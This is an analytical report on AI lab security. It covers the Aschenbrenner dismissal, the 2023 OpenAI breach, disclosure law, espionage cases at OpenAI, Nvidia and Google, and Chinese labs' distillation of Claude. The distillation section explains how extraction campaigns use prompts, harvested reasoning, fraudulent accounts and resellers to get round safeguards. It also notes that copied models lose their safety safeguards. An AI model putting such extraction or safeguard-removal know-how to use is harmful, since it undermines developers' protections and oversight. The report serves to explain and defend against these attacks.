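Aschenbrenner told his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. In 2023, he said, he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, most of whom called it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the leadership about security, he said, and the leadership was unhappy with him. He said the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, and a member of that department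 told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner months later, and its main allegation was that he had leaked information. By his account, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then sent the document to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at the company, and that he did not consider the planning dates sensitive because OpenAI had already published a four-year timeline for its superalignment work.

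He said OpenAI had other complaints, including that he had not been forthcoming when its investigators asked who had received the document. He replied that he had forgotten. He also acknowledged that he had not always been diplomatic about security.

*Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) gives a quite different version of the leak, citing a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking to journalists. No published document settles which version is right.

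OpenAI did not respond when asked for comment in June, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

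Her denial does not address whether he received a warning over the memo. Aschenbrenner's claim is narrower than some summaries of it. When Patel asked him to clarify, he said OpenAI had told him that the warning over the memo was why it was dismissing him for the leak instead of warning him again. If so, OpenAI could believe that it dismissed him for the leak, and he could believe, with some justification, that he would have kept his job if he had never written to the board. But the only public evidence for what OpenAI told him is his own word, and he had an obvious interest in the question.

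Reporting since November 2026 helps Aschenbrenner on one point by showing that his complaint about security was not unusual. The five people in the AsiaOne article said that employees had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Their account does not show why OpenAI dismissed him.

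### Was it the same incident?

The Times treated the 2023 breach as the incident Aschenbrenner had mentioned to Patel, but the dates are hard to reconcile. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner said his "major security incident" occurred after he had joined the company and written his memo.

Aschenbrenner may have been loosely describing when he learned of the earlier breach, or there may have been a second incident later in 2023 that is still unknown to the public. Patel's transcript once linked the phrase to a specific item, but a footnote now states that Aschenbrenner meant a different incident, which it does not identify. Anyone who uses his account as evidence about the early-2023 breach is relying on a connection that OpenAI's dates contradict.

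Other retellings introduced plainer errors within days. Morris wrote that the breach had led Aschenbrenner to send his memo, but the Times had written only that he sent it afterwards. Business Insider described him as a former board member and the memo as an account of the incident, although he said he had written it before the incident. Each error ties the memo or its author more closely to the breach than the original reports do.

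### The general and the senators

On 13 June 2024, three weeks before the Times's story, OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone, a prominent security expert, had joined its board, so the story cannot have prompted his appointment. He would also sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had formed on 28 May. Nakasone is a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying for the United States and protects government systems, and the military's Cyber Command.

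The breach could still have played a part in the appointment, since OpenAI's executives had known about it for more than a year, but OpenAI did not mention it in the announcement. The company said it made the appointment because cybersecurity becomes more important as AI becomes more capable. It gave its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data as examples of what it needed to protect. It did not mention its unpublished methods, which are probably the most valuable thing the hacker obtained.

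The Times story helped prompt five senators to send OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with twelve questions on 22 July 2024. One of the five was Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. The letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) posted online, cited the story twice, once in a list of five press reports that had prompted it and once beside a question about theft. In that question, the senators asked what protections OpenAI had, or planned, to stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They also asked how employees could raise cybersecurity concerns and whether any had done so.

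Most of the senators' questions dealt with matters other than the hack, such as safety testing, agreements that stopped former employees from criticizing OpenAI, and the company's promise to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on safety research. They did not ask who the hacker was, what the hacker had taken or why OpenAI had not called the FBI. They asked for answers by 13 August, but such a letter cannot compel a reply.

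OpenAI replied on 31 July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the 20 per cent promise, pledged not to enforce most non-disparagement agreements and pointed to the new committee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The report mentions no answer about the breach or protection against theft.

In terms of securitization theory, the senators had taken the claim that foreign theft from a lab was a danger seriously enough to ask about it, but had not yet accepted any exceptional measure. Without new laws from Congress, the White House was still relying largely on companies' voluntary commitments, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*.

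### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

The law almost certainly did not require OpenAI to disclose the theft in 2023. The Economic Espionage Act does not require victims to report thefts. California's data-breach law requires a business to notify people when someone acquires certain personal information about them, such as Social Security numbers or medical records, but it does not cover a company's own research. OpenAI's reason for not telling the public was that no customer or partner information had been stolen, a distinction similar to the one in the law.

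Publicly traded companies have a broader duty. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in July 2023 requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A theft of trade secrets can meet that test. But OpenAI was a private company, and the breach happened before the rule was adopted.

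Newer AI laws would probably not have changed the outcome. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. As enacted, the law counts unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. That definition excludes both a stolen forum discussion and the case that most worries advocates of state-grade security, in which a foreign intelligence service secretly copies the weights and nobody is hurt.

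The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act, too, defines an incident by the resulting harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice under the Act, which OpenAI has signed, goes further and sets a five-day deadline for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. OpenAI could reasonably argue that an intruder reading a staff forum is not such a breach. Any report it did file would go to regulators, not to the public.

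OpenAI could therefore probably keep a similar breach quiet today. That may change if it sells shares to the public, as it has been planning to do, because the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule would then apply. Even then, OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the theft was material. The rule also lets the Attorney General delay disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and a theft by a foreign intelligence service is more likely to qualify than one by a lone hacker.

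## What other thefts and spying allegations have surfaced since 2024?

OpenAI called the FBI much sooner the next time. It found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days later, and the Justice Department announced the charge on 13 October.

Several other allegations have surfaced since 2024, but only Ding's case has produced a jury verdict. The others are criminal charges awaiting trial, claims in civil suits, or accounts that reporters attribute to unnamed officials.

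### The recorder at OpenAI

The engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident who joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. The thumb-sized device was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI believes it had been there since about 28 September.

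Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials and business partners, according to *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (ABC News, 2026). Prosecutors told the court that the talks there covered OpenAI's research, product plans and business opportunities, according to *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026).

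Prosecutors allege that Alfozan spent about a month asking an AI agent about meeting-room calendars. They also allege he used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to build a recorder that could run continuously, let him listen live and encrypt its recordings. A hidden camera filmed a man prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television, and investigators later found a similar device in his bag. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify him and that he intended to plant more recorders.

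Investigators could not read the encrypted data on the device. But they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. Prosecutors said many of these involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets". If the dates are right, he must have made the earlier recordings some other way, because the device behind the television was installed only at the end of the month.

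OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he mainly took details of discussions, as the hacker did in 2023, though these details can include algorithmic secrets.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. To convict him, they do not have to prove that anyone discussed a trade secret or that a foreign state would benefit. The US Attorney, Craig Missakian, nevertheless spoke of prosecuting "those who seek to steal our technology". Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

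### How strong is the Saudi connection?

Most of the public evidence comes from a memo that prosecutors filed in October to keep Alfozan in jail. By their account, a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with him throughout 2025 and 2026, told him about a new Saudi AI initiative, and repeatedly tried to recruit him. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

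He had also booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. After the FBI arrested him, his wife left on a flight that prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for and a Saudi military official booked. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to cover his entire bail.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the consulate's offer to a "blank check". He first ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

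Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrongly presuming the investigation was complete. A bail hearing is mainly about whether the defendant will return to court, so Tse's remark reflects the evidence he had seen by November and does not clear Alfozan of spying.

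The evidence shows that people connected to the Saudi state wanted Alfozan and were willing to help him, but not that any of them asked for or received any of the recordings. A government may help a citizen in a foreign jail for ordinary consular reasons. Alfozan could also have wanted the recordings for himself, since he was considering a move to an AI project in Riyadh and, according to CNBC, was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm.

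If prosecutors add a charge of economic espionage, they will probably have less trouble with timing than they did in the Ding case, because the alleged recruitment began long before the September recordings, while the evidence about Ding's public customers dated from months after his charged thefts. Prosecutors would still have to prove the link to the Saudi state, and a member of the royal family is not automatically a government official.

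### The allegations at Nvidia

Nvidia is the main supplier of the chips that frontier labs use. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed who is suspected of spying for China. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) summarises news reports that American officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited her and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies it.

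The spying claim depends on what officials have told reporters about surveillance that is not public, and it concerns a person, not a particular theft. Ma (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage* that Nvidia's board opened an investigation and said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets were compromised. The board said this before it had investigated, so the statement is weak evidence of what the investigation will find.

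According to JC Post's *Spy scandal* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story, Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of another affair, this one with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him eleven days later. Citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", it said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk.

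Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, noted that Nvidia did not name the officials or describe the information behind their assurances. He also cited a report by the news site Semafor that President Trump had called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. A government's assurance is weaker evidence than an independent assessment if its president is lobbying for one outcome.

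*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had no evidence that Huang broke the law. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether secrets were lost, because a spy's target can lose them without breaking any law or noticing the loss.

On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he had no evidence Alice Huang was a spy. According to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026), Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked about a phone and a laptop that Alice Huang had been able to use. He said he had returned both to Nvidia, and when the senator asked whether the Senate could have them examined, he replied, "I'd love to cooperate." A forensic examination might be the best way to find out whether anyone copied company information from the devices, but it could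 not reveal what he said in conversation.

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Smuggling is serious, but it isn't theft of trade secrets, because the buyer of a smuggled server gets computing power and not the design files needed to make the chips.

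William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang drew a similar distinction in *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security. They wrote that Chinese intelligence has a documented history of seeking foreign technology and that investigators had good reason to look into the allegations. But they argued that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation is not evidence that anyone stole technology or that export controls failed, and that each of these problems needs its own proof and remedy. The paper came out before the resignation and the hearings, but the distinction still holds, because Huang's testimony strengthened the evidence of smuggling without adding any evidence of stolen designs.

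### Who warns whom?

The Nvidia affair also raised the question of what the government does for companies that foreign intelligence services target. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided. In *I’m a counterintelligence expert*, Jan Goldman (2026), who teaches at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, asked why the FBI and the CIA had not stopped the relationship.

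The executives' complaint is plausible. A company knows who has downloaded a file or asked for access to a room, while an intelligence agency may know which of the company's contacts works for a foreign service. Passing on a warning could expose how the agency got the information, so it has a reason to share less than it receives. In the Nvidia case, Ma reported that American intelligence officials had raised alarms about the relationship, yet Huang kept his access to Trump and other senior officials.

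*Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called a senior Commerce Department official in the late summer of 2025 to ask whether the department had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. After the call, the department's export-control staff faced limits on their investigation of Megaspeed and had to send any requests to Nvidia through that official. The sequence doesn't prove that the call caused the limits. If it did, Nvidia weakened an inquiry from which it might have learned more about the risk.

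### Chip secrets and Iran

A less prominent case has firmer evidence that files were opened abroad. In February 2026, federal prosecutors charged Samaneh Ghandali, her husband and her sister, all Silicon Valley engineers, with stealing trade secrets about the security of mobile-device processors from Google and other technology companies.

Prosecutors allege that Ghandali transferred hundreds of files to an outside communications platform while she worked at Google. Google's security systems detected this, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. Like Ding, she then signed a statement denying that she had shared confidential information. That December, on the night before the couple travelled to Iran, she allegedly took about two dozen photographs of another company's secrets on her husband's work screen. A device linked to her opened the photographs while she was in Iran.

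The charges are theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage. One defendant allegedly opened photographs of the information on her own device while in Iran, but that does not necessarily mean she gave them to anyone there. The case is also only loosely connected to AI, because phone processors are very different from the machines that train frontier models. It belongs in a list of thefts from AI companies mainly because Google was one of the victims.

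### When the recipient is American

In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot, Grok. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device after selling about $7 million of its stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there.

The following month xAI sued OpenAI as well, alleging that it had hired away xAI employees to get source code and knowledge of how xAI runs its data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but let xAI file a new one. She found that xAI had described misconduct by its former employees without adequately connecting it to OpenAI.

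The allegations against Li are close to what prosecutors proved against Ding. In each case, an engineer with legitimate access copied his employer's files while arranging to work for someone else. xAI argued that its files could save a competitor years of work and billions of dollars, and the government's experts made a similar argument about Google's designs. The files Li allegedly took were arguably closer to a frontier lab's core work, since they concerned model development and not only hardware. Yet the xAI cases proceeded as a dispute between companies over injunctions and damages.

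If OpenAI obtains xAI's methods, xAI loses its advantage, but the United States doesn't. A government that wants to keep a national lead in AI will therefore care more about a leak to China than one to another American company. But where the secrets end up doesn't change how skilful the theft was or how good the lab's security was.

Stealing trade secrets can lead to criminal charges and a prison sentence even when the recipient is American. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, took files before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, and the companies settled in 2018. Prosecutors then charged Levandowski with theft of trade secrets, the same crime for which Ding stands convicted. He pleaded guilty to one count, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, about one and a half times Ding's sentence. Trump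 pardoned him before he served it.

### The incidents compared

News coverage often groups these cases together. For example, Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) called the Nvidia affair, the OpenAI recorder and the Google theft a "slew of AI security scares". The table lists them separately and adds the two leaks of model weights that RAND cited in 2024. The table leaves out distillation, which doesn't involve entering a lab's systems.

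| Incident and status | Year | Route | Asset taken | Suspected beneficiary | Evidence of state direction | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ding: convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage by the judge; both sides appealing | 2022–23 | Insider | Chip and data-centre designs | Ding and his start-up | None; later plans to sell to Chinese public bodies | Google noticed a later upload |
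| Meta: confirmed leak | 2023 | Leak after Meta shared the model with researchers | Model weights | Anyone who downloaded them | None | The files appeared online |
| OpenAI forum: breach confirmed, details from unnamed sources | 2023 | Outside hacker | Staff discussions of technology | Unknown | None; OpenAI says the hacker was a private individual | Not public; the press reported it in 2024 |
| Google and other companies, Ghandali and two relatives: charged | 2023 | Insiders | Processor security files | Not established | None public; photographs opened in Iran | Google's monitoring caught some transfers |
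| Mistral: confirmed leak | 2024 | Leak by a customer's employee | Model weights | Anyone who downloaded them | None | The files appeared online |
| xAI, Li and other former employees: alleged in civil suits | 2025 | Departing insiders | Confidential files and source code | OpenAI, which denies it | None | xAI's own investigation |
| OpenAI, Alfozan: charged with eavesdropping | 2026 | Insider with a hidden recorder | Recorded conversations | Not established; possibly Saudi interests | Contact with a royal and help after arrest; no known request for recordings | OpenAI found the device |
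| Nvidia, Alice Huang: reported, mostly from unnamed officials | Public in 2026 | Relationship with the chief executive | None confirmed | China, which denies it | Reported surveillance, not public | Press reports |

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a spy. The only confirmed losses of weights are the leaks from Meta and Mistral, which made the files public, so anyone, including a foreign government, could have downloaded them.

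Evidence that someone took secrets and evidence that a state was involved mostly come from different cases. Ding's theft is the best documented, and as far as the court could tell, it was a private venture. When the Justice Department announced the first charges against him in March 2024, it quoted an official who said Ding was working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China. In the Nvidia case, officials reportedly have surveillance pointing to a Chinese intelligence service, but nobody has identified a secret that the service obtained. The OpenAI recorder case comes closest to combining the two kinds of evidence, but it is not known whom the recordings were for.

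Insiders account for most of the alleged thefts, which fits the ranking that RAND's experts gave to human intelligence. But Google noticed uploads from its own network and OpenAI found a device in its own building, while a skilled outside hacker would try to leave no such evidence. The known cases are therefore a poor measure of how much trouble labs have with foreign hackers, though they are good evidence that labs have trouble with their own staff.

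## Is copying a model through its outputs a form of espionage?

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It is unclear whether that counts as espionage, or even as theft.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at analysing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which tells Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The company sends variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times with different problems, and saves each problem with Claude's answer. It then trains its own model, the "student", on these pairs. The student predicts each answer piece by piece, and training adjusts its weights to make the words of Claude, the "teacher", more likely.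 With enough pairs, the student starts to handle new problems much as Claude would.

The most valuable part of an answer is often the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before replying, because it shows the student model how to reach the right answer. A company can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

Labs routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing that the technique is "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way, and academics often distil companies' models for research. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, meaning a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without permission.

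### An imitation, not a copy

Stealing the weights gives a thief the model itself, while distillation produces only an imitation, whose quality depends on the distiller's own model, chips and choice of questions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. A distiller also doesn't obtain the original model's design or training methods, and can copy only models that the lab lets customers use. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public but which a thief inside its network might still reach.

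But distillation is easier to repeat. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reported that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

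A model trained on another model's outputs does not inherit the original's safeguards. Stealing the weights differs little in this respect, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train the safeguards away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, put the computing cost of removing them from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars.

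### The numbers

The first company accused was DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose cheap model alarmed American investors in January 2025. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI has called attention to distillation since early 2025 and made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers in February 2026, according to Newsday.

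That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about one per cent of the total to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers.

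In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are those totals divided by the number of days.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
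| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The exchanges also served different purposes. Anthropic wrote that Zhipu had used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. It also wrote that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's replies, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period.

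None of these figures measures how much the Chinese models improved as a result. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. That may be true, but the published counts don't establish it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

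### What the US government alleges

In the April memo, Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also promised that the government would share intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, The Next Web reported.

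On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. The advisory offers some corroboration of that report, but the two are not fully independent, because the agencies cited industry disclosures and their description of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours matches what Anthropic published in February. Their allegations about GPT, Gemini and Grok presumably rest on other evidence.

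The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading, because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. However, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Data from those later models could have helped DeepSeek improve V3 afterwards, but it couldn't have lowered the cost of the first version. Only some of the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have contributed to the first version.

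The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government directed the campaigns. The chairmen of the two House committees were less careful in November, writing that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

One finding in Anthropic's September report is evidence against close state control. Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, and so sent an American company surveillance data from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek exposed working login details for a Russian government database in the same way. A Chinese intelligence service running the operation would probably not have allowed either disclosure.

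### The replies from China

The three labs that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. None of the six firms in the September advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement*, it argued that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the American ones, and that some Chinese models lead in certain capabilities. The first point is weak because a company can start distilling a new model within a day and can keep using older ones. The second is better evidence that Chinese labs do more than imitate.

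The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. CSET observed that the ministry was rejecting the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), does not address the fake accounts. The ministry's comparison with American companies also fails to account for permission. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids what it says these labs did. The ministry had a stronger argument when it objected that the United States was using security agencies to back up companies' user agreements, including their broad geographic restrictions.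 It promised countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies.

Some Chinese critics say that Anthropic is trying to protect its position. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Tian Feng called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the labs that Anthropic named three months later, so he isn't a neutral observer. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic had made the matter one of national security and used it to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic had supported those controls before, so it had political as well as commercial reasons to publicise the campaigns. Those motives are a reason to want other evidence for its counts, though they don't imply that the counts are false.

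### Theft, fraud or breach of contract?

A model's answers are hard to protect as trade secrets, because the information has to be secret and a lab sells the answers to anyone who signs up. The weights and training methods are secret, but someone who copies a model through its outputs does not get them.

A lab has a stronger trade-secret claim to a chain of thought it hides. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original and tries to prevent its extraction. Anthropic could argue that it took reasonable measures to protect something valuable, and that the other labs bypassed them.

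A lab might also argue that its model's answers are secret as a collection even if no single answer is. The company in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) let anyone look up life-insurance quotes one at a time. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking millions of them with a bot could still be misappropriation of the company's secret database. The analogy is imperfect because the bot copied parts of an existing database, while a distiller gets the model to write new answers.

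How a distiller gets access also matters. The law's exception for reverse engineering helps someone who distils a model through an account opened honestly. But the trade-secret statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, and opening accounts under false identities looks like misrepresentation.

Even if a court found that a trade secret had been acquired by improper means, economic espionage would still require a link to a foreign state. The agencies' phrase about "awareness" does not establish that link, because § 1831 depends on what the thief knew or intended, not on what the government knew. On that evidence alone, a company that distils Claude to improve its own product looks like the private beneficiary the judge saw in the Ding case.

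Breach of contract is much easier to show. Anthropic says the campaigns violated its terms of service, and a contract claim does not depend on secrecy. But collecting damages from a company in China that signed up under another name would be difficult. According to Anthropic, the reseller networks also use stolen credit cards and access keys, which is criminal whatever the buyer does with the answers. On the public evidence, the clearest crime is fraud to get access to the model, and calling the copying itself espionage stretches the term's legal meaning.

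In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert distillation attacks "that cross the line into IP theft", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), which suggests that some distillation is not theft. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably too weak to deal with coordinated extraction on an industrial scale.

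The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would let officials punish a distiller without persuading a court that a model's answers are trade secrets. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026, a week after its introduction. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

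### What stops a paying customer

Guarded buildings and vetted staff don't stop distillation, because the distiller uses the service the lab sells. A lab has to check its customers, watch for coordinated traffic and limit how much of its model's reasoning it reveals. Anthropic does all three, and it requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. In October it reported that its safeguards had, in early results, cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, and that its filters might block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases.

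If one lab acts alone to block this kind of copying, the copiers may just switch to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model. Resellers also spread their traffic across companies. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

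Intelligence sharing is more useful against distillation than against an employee who steals secrets. Each lab sees only its own traffic, and the government may know things that none of the labs can see, such as who owns a reseller. Anthropic traced one reseller to a MiniMax shell company with no obvious links to its parent. The September advisory called on model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they know, but SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

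Customer checks can also miss a distiller that never deals with the lab directly. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. The agencies also suggested that labs should secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers too, with no way of knowing.

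Advocates of locking down research sites can reply that distillation shows what their adversary wants. Companies that will open thousands of fake accounts to imitate Claude would surely value the original. Just Security argues that the government has its own interest, because China's policy of military-civil fusion could carry extracted capabilities into its military and intelligence systems. Zhipu, for example, was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations on security grounds, when it targeted cyber capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

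The reply is persuasive about motive but weaker on the kind of attack that state-grade security is meant to stop. Running fake accounts takes very different skills from penetrating a lab's network, and the published accusations do not show an intelligence service doing either. Easy distillation may even have reduced the incentive to steal weights. If so, that incentive will grow as labs make distillation harder, so better customer checks could make it more important to protect weights.

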